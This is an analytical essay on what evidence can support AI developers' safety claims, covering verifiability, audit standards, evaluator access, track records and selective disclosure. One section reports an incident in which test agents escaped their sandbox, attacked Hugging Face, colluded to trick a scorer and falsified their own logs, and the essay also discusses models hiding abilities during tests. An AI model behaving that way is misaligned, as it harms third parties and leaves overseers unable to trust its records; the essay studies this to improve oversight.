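# What Counts as Usable Evidence About an AI System's Safety

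## Safety claims and what makes evidence about them usable

Developers of advanced AI systems publish statements about how safe those systems are. A company may report that its new model lacks some dangerous ability, or that its staff tested the model before release as company policy requires. Customers, insurers and governments act on these statements, mostly without any way to check them. A safety claim is a developer's statement about the safety of a system, or about the company's own safety practices, that could be true or false. "We ran the cyberattack tests before launch" qualifies, but "We take safety seriously" hardly does, since it is difficult to imagine what would show it to be false.

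The developer almost always knows more about a system's safety than the people who must rely on its word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests, and that they keep much of this private. They have some good reasons to do so, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but they also benefit from being believed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest: the company that judges whether a system is safe enough is also competing for market position, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early. Where buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, careless developers can also make the same claims at lower cost. Even if a developer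 is honest, an unsupported statement gives outsiders little help in judging whether it is true.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that the ethics principles then fashionable among AI companies gave outsiders little to hold those companies to. They proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments could show to be more or less likely. They also conceded that not all important claims can be verified.

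### Four test claims

Four claims span most of the range, from the behaviour of a single model to the contents of a whole company:

- Capability: the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided.
- Identity: the model that evaluators tested is the model that the company serves to its customers.
- Procedure: the company followed its own release rule, for instance a promise to finish certain tests before launch.
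- Completeness: no more dangerous model is running inside the company.

An evaluator here is a person or body outside the developer that tests systems or reviews evidence. Evaluators can refute the capability claim with one successful attack. Supporting it takes longer, because a hundred failed attempts may only mean that nobody found the right approach. The identity claim becomes outdated when the system changes, and Brundage and colleagues noted in their 2026 paper that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders the access to reassess them. The procedure claim is about people and dates, so the evidence for it is in company records, and questioning the model does not help.

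Completeness is the hardest claim to support, because it asserts that the company has no systems missing from its list. The capability claim is also negative, but the evaluator has the model and can keep trying to make it attack something, which is impossible with a model they have never heard of. Even if an evaluator examined every system on the list and found each one harmless, the completeness claim would still depend on a list the company drew up.

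*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why outside sources provide little evidence about AI models that only a company's employees use. When a product is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Internal models don't get this public scrutiny, so regulators cannot reliably work out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because regulators need this information to conduct oversight, but could compel companies to disclose it only through oversight.

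The wording of the completeness claim also causes problems. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, so the claim, read literally, would often be false even at an ordinary company. Staff also continuously retrain internal systems and connect them to one another, so it can be unclear where one model ends and the next begins. Anyone checking the claim first has to decide what counts as a separate model and how to compare the danger of two models.

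### Information sets and verifiability

Whether someone can check a claim depends on their information set, which is everything they can observe when judging it. The term comes from game theory, where it refers to the positions in a game that a player cannot tell apart. A poker player, for example, sees their own hand and the cards on the table but cannot tell which of many possible deals of the remaining cards is the actual one.

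A claim is verifiable, relative to a party's information set, when no situation in which it is false would look the same to that party as one in which it is true. Let O(w) be everything the party would observe in situation w. The claim is verifiable for that party if, whenever O(w) = O(w′), it is either true in both w and w′ or false in both. Verifiability therefore depends on both the claim and the observer.

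Suppose a developer publishes its model's low score on a set of hacking tasks and claims that the model cannot carry out a serious attack. The developer may have kept hacking material out of the training data, so that the model never learned the skill. Or the model may have learned it, and a late round of training then taught it to answer badly whenever a prompt resembled a known test. The public sees the same document and score in both cases. Someone with the training logs, the developer's records of what went into each training run and when, can tell the cases apart because the second includes an extra run.

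The logs still do not make the capability claim verifiable. A model might pick up hacking from ordinary programming material, leaving no obvious sign in the logs, or the developer might delete the incriminating run before handing them over. In both cases the claim is false, but the logs look the same as they would if it were true. More evidence can only rule out possibilities, and someone has to think of a possibility before they can look for evidence against it. Selective disclosure, which is publishing favourable evidence and withholding the rest, works by giving the public too little information to distinguish situations where a claim is true from those where it is false.

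Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test score can establish that a model lacks a property, because a model that hides the property during testing produces the same record of behaviour as a model that never had it. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support inferring the claim. A fragile claim may well be true. They accept that behaviour is enough to show that a model has a capability, or to put bounds on its bias.

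The argument seems right if "verify" is meant strictly. It leaves open how often a model would manage to hide a property that thoroughly, and a regulator who has to decide about a launch next month will want at least a rough estimate.

### How much a piece of evidence weighs

Few safety claims pass the strict test for anyone outside the company. Evidence can still make a claim more or less likely, which is all that the 2020 definition of a verifiable claim asked for. The standard measure of its weight is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, write it as odds and multiply:

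odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a model would pass a test 90% of the time when the capability claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. After a pass, an observer who started out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, is at 4.5 to 1, a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%. A failure would change the same observer's estimate more, because its likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.8, or one eighth, which lowers the probability to about 11%.

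Two people can read the same result correctly and still disagree about the launch because they started with different levels of confidence in the claim. After a pass, a sceptic who gave the claim a 10% chance of being true arrives at only 33%, while someone who began at 90% arrives at nearly 98%.

The 20% rate at which dangerous models pass is the harder of the two inputs to estimate. An evaluator needs models that are known to be dangerous, and some idea of how well such a model or its developer could hide the danger. If dangerous models passed 80% of the time, a pass would move the undecided observer only from 50% to 53%, and the test would be almost useless. If they always failed, a pass would settle the matter, and anyone who saw one could verify the claim. Seth and Sankarapu's point about hidden properties concerns the opposite extreme, where the evidence is equally likely whether or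 not the model is dangerous, so the ratio is 1.

Repeating a test adds less evidence than running a second, independent one. Passing two independent tests would give a combined ratio of about 20 and a probability of 95%. But a dangerous model that passes because of a blind spot in the test will pass again on the second run, so the observer should stay at 82%.

### What financial auditors ask of evidence

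Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem. Managers know a company's accounts better than its shareholders do and gain from making them look good, and the auditor has to form an opinion largely from material the company supplies. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standard on evidence, ISA 500, and Ireland's version is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500, Audit Evidence* (2023). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

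Both standards require evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Quality depends on relevance (whether the evidence bears on the statement in question) and reliability (how far the auditor can trust it, given its source and nature). An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is better. Under the American standard, though, obtaining more of the same type of evidence "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence", just as rerunning a test does not reveal problems the test cannot detect.

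The relevance of evidence can depend on whether the auditor is looking for overstatement or understatement. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can check the debts in the ledger. Checking the ledger won't reveal missing debts, because they have no entries. To find those, IAASA directs the auditor to later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' own statements and records of goods received that match no invoice. The completeness claim about AI raises the same problem. Testing the models on the company's list cannot reveal a model that the company left off it, so an evaluator has to look for traces of hidden models elsewhere, perhaps in records of computing use. This is an advantage for accountants, since every debt has a creditor who keeps separate books, while a model that runs on the company's own machines may have no such counterpart.

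On reliability, the two standards give broadly the same ranking:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is better than evidence from inside it.
- Internal records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over how staff produce and keep them.
- Original documents are better than copies.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that arrives indirectly. IAASA's example is watching a control in operation, as opposed to asking about it.

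A manager's written statement ranks below direct observation because it depends on the manager's knowledge, memory and interests, and a fault in any of these can lead the manager to sign a false claim. Suppose managers would sign every time the claim is true and 95% of the time when it is false. A signature would then raise an undecided auditor's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 51%. An auditor who watches the staff carry out the procedure doesn't depend on the manager. But both standards acknowledge that observation covers only the moment when the auditor is looking, and that people may behave differently when watched. AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

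IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580, Written Representations* (2018) treats written statements from management as necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own, and even a reliable one does not reduce the other evidence the auditor must collect. Under an archived American standard from the PCAOB, they likewise do not substitute for audit procedures. Auditors ask for them anyway, partly because they cannot conclude that management has handed over all the relevant information without asking whether it has. If management refuses to confirm this, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts. An AI evaluator could similarly ask a developer to sign a statement that it has handed over all the relevant information. A signature would be weak evidence that the statement is true, but a refusal to sign would be useful information.

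ISA 500 is under revision. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed stronger requirements for judging the relevance and reliability of audit evidence, and a new definition of audit evidence to suit digital records. Comments are due by 15 December.

### Kinds of access, and who gets them

What an AI evaluator can observe depends mostly on the access the developer provides. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sorted this access into types, borrowing some terms from software testing. To understand the types, it helps to know that a model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds. Its activations are the values it computes while processing a particular input.

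| Access | What the evaluator gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs | Test questions and attempts to get round safeguards |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal signals, such as word probabilities or selected activations | Attacks that use those signals as a guide |
| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and architecture | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training to bring out dormant abilities |
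| Outside-the-box | Information about how the company built, tested and deployed the model, such as documents, logs, data and staff | Review of the developer's methods, training data and internal test results |

Black-, grey- and white-box access form a scale. Outside-the-box access, such as access to internal memos, is separate, and an evaluator could have either kind without the other. An evaluator with full white-box access to a model, for example, might learn nothing about whether the company followed its release rule. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, a compromise for developers who fear theft, which lets evaluators run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

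An evaluation measures something, such as how many of fifty hacking tasks a model completes, and a developer can run one on its own model. An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, though writers on AI often use the word for any structured outside test. For example, an auditor might check whether the company ran the fifty tasks before launch, as its policy requires. If the developer tells somebody the score, that is a disclosure. A disclosure regime is a set of rules on what a developer must tell the public or a regulator, whether or not anyone checks that it is true. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside work with deep access to non-public information, which in their view was not yet an established practice at the end of 2025.

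Evidence about safety has three audiences, and each has access to different information. The public sees published documents and whatever it can learn from using the product. Evaluators see what their agreements with the developer allow, which in most cases is black-box access. When they get more, the developer can often influence the timing and scope of their work and what they publish. A regulator may have the legal power to demand internal records, but it has to know what to ask for.

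Evidence also loses detail as it passes from one audience to another. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version with an assurance level. An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence tied to the access and effort behind the audit. The public then relies on the auditor's word about documents that few other outsiders have read. How reliable that word is depends a good deal on who paid for the audit and who could edit the report.

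## Evidence from past behaviour

Developers often cite a system's track record as a reason to trust it. "Track record" can mean how the system behaved in use, what incidents occurred, or whether the developer kept its earlier promises, and these support different claims. Large numbers of harmless uses help estimate how often a system fails. An incident report shows that a particular failure can happen, but usually not how often, because nobody counted the times it could have happened but did not. Kept promises are evidence about the company's conduct, so they bear on the procedure claim but hardly at all on what a model can do.

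### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model has handled n requests without a failure, where a failure might be helping a user to plan an attack. Let p be the probability that it fails on any one request. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A high p would make such a run very unlikely, so the run puts an upper limit on p. By convention, statisticians often set the limit at the value of p for which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

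(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At ten million uses a day, a system that fails at that rate fails 30,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but it could still be worrying. A model that fails once in a thousand requests, or 10,000 times a day at the same volume, has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean trials.

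The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the system does not change, that later use resembles the trials, and that somebody notices every failure. AI developers rarely meet all of these conditions. If the 1,000 trials consist of ten requests, each reworded a hundred times, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, which would raise the limit to about 26%. If reviewers catch only one failure in ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 1,000 trials with no reported failure. Some failures are easy to miss because a user who gets dangerous help from a chatbot has no reason to complain. Ordinary requests are also weak evidence of how the system will respond to a user who deliberately looks for a way round the safeguards and will use it repeatedly once they find it.

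A new model version breaks the assumption that the system has not changed, and often the other assumptions as well. Suppose version 1 answered a million requests without a failure and version 2 has answered 1,000 without one. If only version 2's own record counts, the limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, not 0.0003%. Discarding all of the old record seems too strict if the developer only fixed a formatting problem. But counting all of it assumes that retraining left the relevant behaviour unchanged, which is what the developer is supposed to show. People also give a more capable model harder tasks and more freedom to act, and monitoring designed around the old version's mistakes may miss new ones. Outsiders may not know that the version has changed unless they can check which one is running.

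### Why counting works for driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because they cause harm often enough for people to count it. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. It started from the death rate on American roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death, by the same formula that gives 3/n. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

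That is the minimum, since it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock point out that a safer car is harder to assess because its failures are rarer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to set a similar limit on the injury rate.

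Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 against about 1,020), and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death (about 3 against 58). The first gap is far too large to be chance, and the second is still clear despite the much smaller numbers.

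The distance is almost exactly what the RAND calculation required, but it does not establish that the cars kill fewer people. The RAND figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Its analysis covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways. It also pools many software releases, on the grounds that splitting the miles between them would leave too little data for each. To approve a new release, the company relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It then uses the road record to check whether that process has been working.

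These are Waymo's own figures, but outsiders can check many of them. The crash counts come from reports that a federal regulator requires, and Waymo publishes the data behind its comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result in a smaller study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

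General-purpose AI models have no equivalent of this driving record. For cars, miles are a sensible measure of exposure to risk, police reports provide a human baseline, and crashes usually cause damage that somebody reports. An AI developer can count conversations, but most of them gave the model no opportunity to help with, say, a biological attack. The developer also has no obvious human rate to compare with the model's.

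### Catastrophes and new abilities

Counting past failures doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Showing with 95% confidence that a disaster happens less than once in fifty years of worldwide use would take about 150 years without one, and developers would replace the system many times before then. Estimating the rate more precisely would require dozens of the disasters that the evidence is supposed to help prevent.

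When a model has an ability that no earlier model had, there is no relevant record of past behaviour. Earlier models may have caused no harm only because they lacked the ability. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Years of harmless use of earlier chatbots could not have shown how a model with that ability would use it.

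A single bad event can still refute the capability claim, however many harmless uses came before it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is one copy of a model working through a task with software tools. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Outsiders could not have learned about the research model from the behaviour of OpenAI's products, so a public record of good behaviour could not help establish the completeness claim.

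OpenAI's own account shows that assuming somebody notices every failure can be a serious mistake. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service. But the incident response leaders did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered, and testing resumed two days later.

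The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert came on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. So on 18 July, OpenAI could have said in good faith that it knew of no such attack by its models.

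The conditions also differed from those in OpenAI's products. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says its production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the incident is weak evidence of how often the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would do something similar. It is still strong evidence of what the models could do without those safeguards.

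### Reconstructing what the agents did

OpenAI let outside researchers reconstruct part of the incident, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes both what they found and the terms on which they worked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members, and the third investigator came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with questions and gaps they had raised. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

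- Which models took part, and were they in internal use or intended for release?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
- What were their main actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

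The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents seem to have aimed mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR also thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time could therefore have underestimated what the models could do together.

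OpenAI might have left out important transcripts. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they had a much larger set. To check what was missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. Financial auditors look for missing debts similarly, but they can check suppliers' records, whereas the investigators got both the messages and the transcripts from OpenAI.

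OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. By OpenAI's account, agents had already been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. Neither was in scope. The agreement also excluded the following:

- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards
- the extent of the security breach
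- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training

Nor could the investigators put questions to the research model, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR says these agents made errors, often sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading, and could have lied without anyone noticing. It also says a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without them.

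### Was the investigation independent?

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. According to the redaction statement on the first page (an evaluator's public note on what the developer removed and whether it mattered), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment for the work, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges in a footnote that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

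Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, called the access "an excellent precedent" in a summary published under the same title. Critics objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions and reviewed the text, and could decline to invite the same people next time. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the terms as a sign that how much authority auditors should have is still unresolved. They add that this was the only external investigation and that the incident triggered no mandatory report.

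The critics seem right about the terms, but those terms do not weaken every finding equally. Although OpenAI had already admitted the attack, it had little to gain from outsiders reporting that about 700 agents took part. Findings like that are more credible because they remained after the company's review. The lack of criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, however, is no evidence that they were adequate, because the investigators had agreed not to assess them. They would have published no criticism either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

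### Records within the system's reach

The investigators also found that agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the test's scorer rather than the humans in charge. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The message records were also in some doubt because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained wider control of its infrastructure, but METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed them in any important way.

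If an AI system can edit its own log, the log is about as reliable as the system. The company could then hand over false records without knowing it, even if every employee were honest, whereas an auditor of company accounts mainly has to worry about people falsifying the books. Developers therefore need to copy logs, as events happen, to a place where the system cannot change or delete them. Tamper-evident logs can help reveal any later changes.

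### Promises kept and broken

Several groups have tried to score how well AI companies keep their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed 16 companies on eight commitments, which 15 of them made in 2023 and the other a year later. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and awarded a point for each item that the company's public documents showed it had done. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. For protecting model weights against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

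A company could score zero on a promise it had kept, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and just one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company with excellent security might reasonably keep the details to itself. A company could also raise its score by publishing more about what it already does. The researchers found many of the commitments too vague to show what would count as keeping them, and recommend that future ones specify the evidence required.

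A promise to publish a policy by a certain date is easier to check, because if nobody can find the policy after that date, the company has probably broken the promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt and publish policies on the most severe risks from their models, including the point at which a risk would become intolerable. The following February, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, Mistral and xAI.

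More recent evidence concerns promises that companies would have to make sacrifices to keep. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

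The index's grades involve a lot of judgement. Seven experts decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and on two of the 37 indicators companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. The evidence of changes to the pledges depends less on the panel's opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

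A reasonable argument for making a pause conditional is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a company that rewrites a rule before the rule applies never technically breaks it, so a count of broken promises would miss the change. Anyone checking whether a company followed its release rule needs to know which version was in force when the company made its decision, and when that version replaced the previous one.

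Kept promises are a poor guide to what a company will do when keeping its word is hard, because most of the promises in these scorings are easy to keep. Suppose a committed developer keeps 95% of its easy promises and an opportunistic one keeps 90%, since both like the publicity. If each promise counts as independent evidence, ten kept promises multiply the odds that a developer is committed by only about 1.7, which moves an undecided observer from 50% to 63%. Now suppose that keeping a harder promise means losing months to a competitor, and that the committed developer keeps such promises 80% of the time and the opportunistic one 20%. One kept promise of this kind moves the same observer from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but published scorings include many easy promises and very few hard ones.

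The company itself may also change. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a developer that starts out motivated by safety comes under pressure to maximise profit, because it needs resources to stay at the frontier. If so, the promises it kept when it was small and had little to lose are weaker evidence of what it will do later, just as an old model's clean record is weaker evidence about its successor.

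## What public documents can and cannot show

Outsiders learn about a company's promises, and about most of its safety testing, from documents that the company itself publishes. Three kinds matter most:

- A system card, also called a model card or model report, accompanies a new model and gives the results of the developer's tests on it.
- A safety framework is a policy that describes in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company will do if a model gains them.
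- A risk report is a company's argument about how much danger its models pose overall, given its safeguards. The public version may be less complete than the private one, as with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood last December. All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for released models and a process for updating the policy. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit the company to tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. Without that commitment, a company could follow its framework fully and still miss a dangerous ability because its testers made little effort to find it.

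### What a reader can check

A reader can start by checking whether a company's documents agree. If the framework requires a certain test before release, the system card should report that test, with a date before the launch. A contradiction could refute the company's claim that it followed its own procedure, but agreement is weaker evidence because the same company wrote both documents and can easily make them match.

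Readers can also supply context that the company left out. When Google DeepMind published chemical and biological test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Anyone could have made this comparison, and it makes the results look more worrying than the company's chart did.

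Old documents can show when a company has stopped disclosing something. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used in training, but did not do so in 2025.

A published statement also records what a company claimed on a particular date, so an incident, leak or lawsuit can later show that the claim was false. The prospect of exposure gives companies a reason to be accurate, but exposure can come too late for the people harmed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) cites Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A company can also protect itself with vague wording. "We found no evidence of serious risk" may remain true after a disaster, especially if the company did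 not search thoroughly.

### Why silence should give bad news away

Readers can try to learn something from what a company chooses to leave out of its documents. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions readers can work out everything the company is hiding, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose each developer's model has a safety score from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it with proof or say nothing, but cannot publish a false one. Buyers pay more for models they believe to be safer.

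1. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would assume that each model had the average score of 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then gain by publishing.
2. Once they publish, buyers know that the silent developers all score below 50, with an average of 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too.
3. The average among those still silent falls to 12.5, so developers with scores above 12.5 publish.
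4. The process continues until the only developer with no reason to publish is one with a score of 0.

Buyers should therefore treat a silent developer as if it had the worst possible score. If this worked for AI, governments would only have to punish false statements, because competition would push developers to publish their scores. But the argument holds only if buyers know the developer has a score, can check it and understand what it means, and if publishing costs nothing, all of which are doubtful for AI.

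### Where the argument fails for AI

The economist Ronald Dye examined the first assumption in 1985. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and cannot prove it. Buyers can no longer assume the worst about a silent developer, because it may have nothing to report. Unravelling now stops at a score of about 41. Developers with higher scores publish, and those with lower scores stay silent, as do those that never tested. Buyers treat every silent model as a 41, because the silent group mixes untested models, which average 50, with tested ones that average about 21. A developer whose model scored 5 therefore gains 36 points by staying silent. Even if 90% of developers had run the test, the cut-off would only fall to 24.

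An AI developer may well not have run a particular test. Wan and colleagues found that only four of 13 companies published results from pre-release risk tests of their main model when they released it. For the other nine, public documents often do not show whether the company ran no tests or ran some and kept the results private.

Readers also have few ways to check the results companies publish. Only two of the 13 companies released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat their tests of a model's abilities, and only IBM did so for tests of risks. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score might partly reflect memorized answers. A published score of 90 does not distinguish safe developers from others if a developer that scored 20 could publish the same number undetected.

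Even honest results may be hard to compare, because companies present them in different forms. In its system card for o3, OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked them to choose one correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. This doesn't look like concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But a developer that wanted to conceal an improvement could choose such a format.

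A careful developer may have good reasons to leave something out of its public documents. Details of a biological test could help someone build a weapon, and Wan and colleagues suggest that companies fear lawsuits if they describe their models' risks or training data. Laws that require every developer to run and report the same test would remove some innocent explanations for an omission, so readers could draw stronger conclusions from it.

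### One pass in ten tries

Developers can also run a test several times and publish only the best result. In the earlier example, a safe model passed a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, so a single pass raised an observer's confidence that the model was safe from 50% to 82%.

Now suppose that the developer runs the test ten times, reports one pass and does not mention the other attempts. The probability that an unsafe model passes at least once is

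1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once, and an unsafe model has about an 89% chance of doing so, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 / 0.89 = 1.12. After seeing the reported pass, an undecided reader should move only from 50% to 53% confidence that the model is safe.

| Attempts before the reported pass | Unsafe model passes at least once | Undecided reader's confidence after the report |
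|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

The published sentence can be "the model passed the test" in every row. Readers who assume one attempt will be far too confident if there were ten. Readers who think one and ten attempts are equally likely should be about 63% confident.

The unreported attempts contain most of the information. A safe model would typically pass nine of the ten tests, and an unsafe one would pass two. Nine passes would favour safety by roughly 95,000 to 1, so reporting all ten results would almost settle whether the model is safe.

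These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If they share a blind spot, extra attempts help the developer less, and a reported pass is stronger evidence than the table suggests. But the developer can also change the model version, prompts or scoring rule between attempts. In tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score looks good, it might report only the score for the version with safeguards on. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, that version can look less dangerous than it will be once users find a way round the safeguards.

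### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-measured case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking, which companies use in their marketing. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They identified 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories in samples of the site's contests between January and March 2025. Meta's versions were tested shortly before it released Llama 4.

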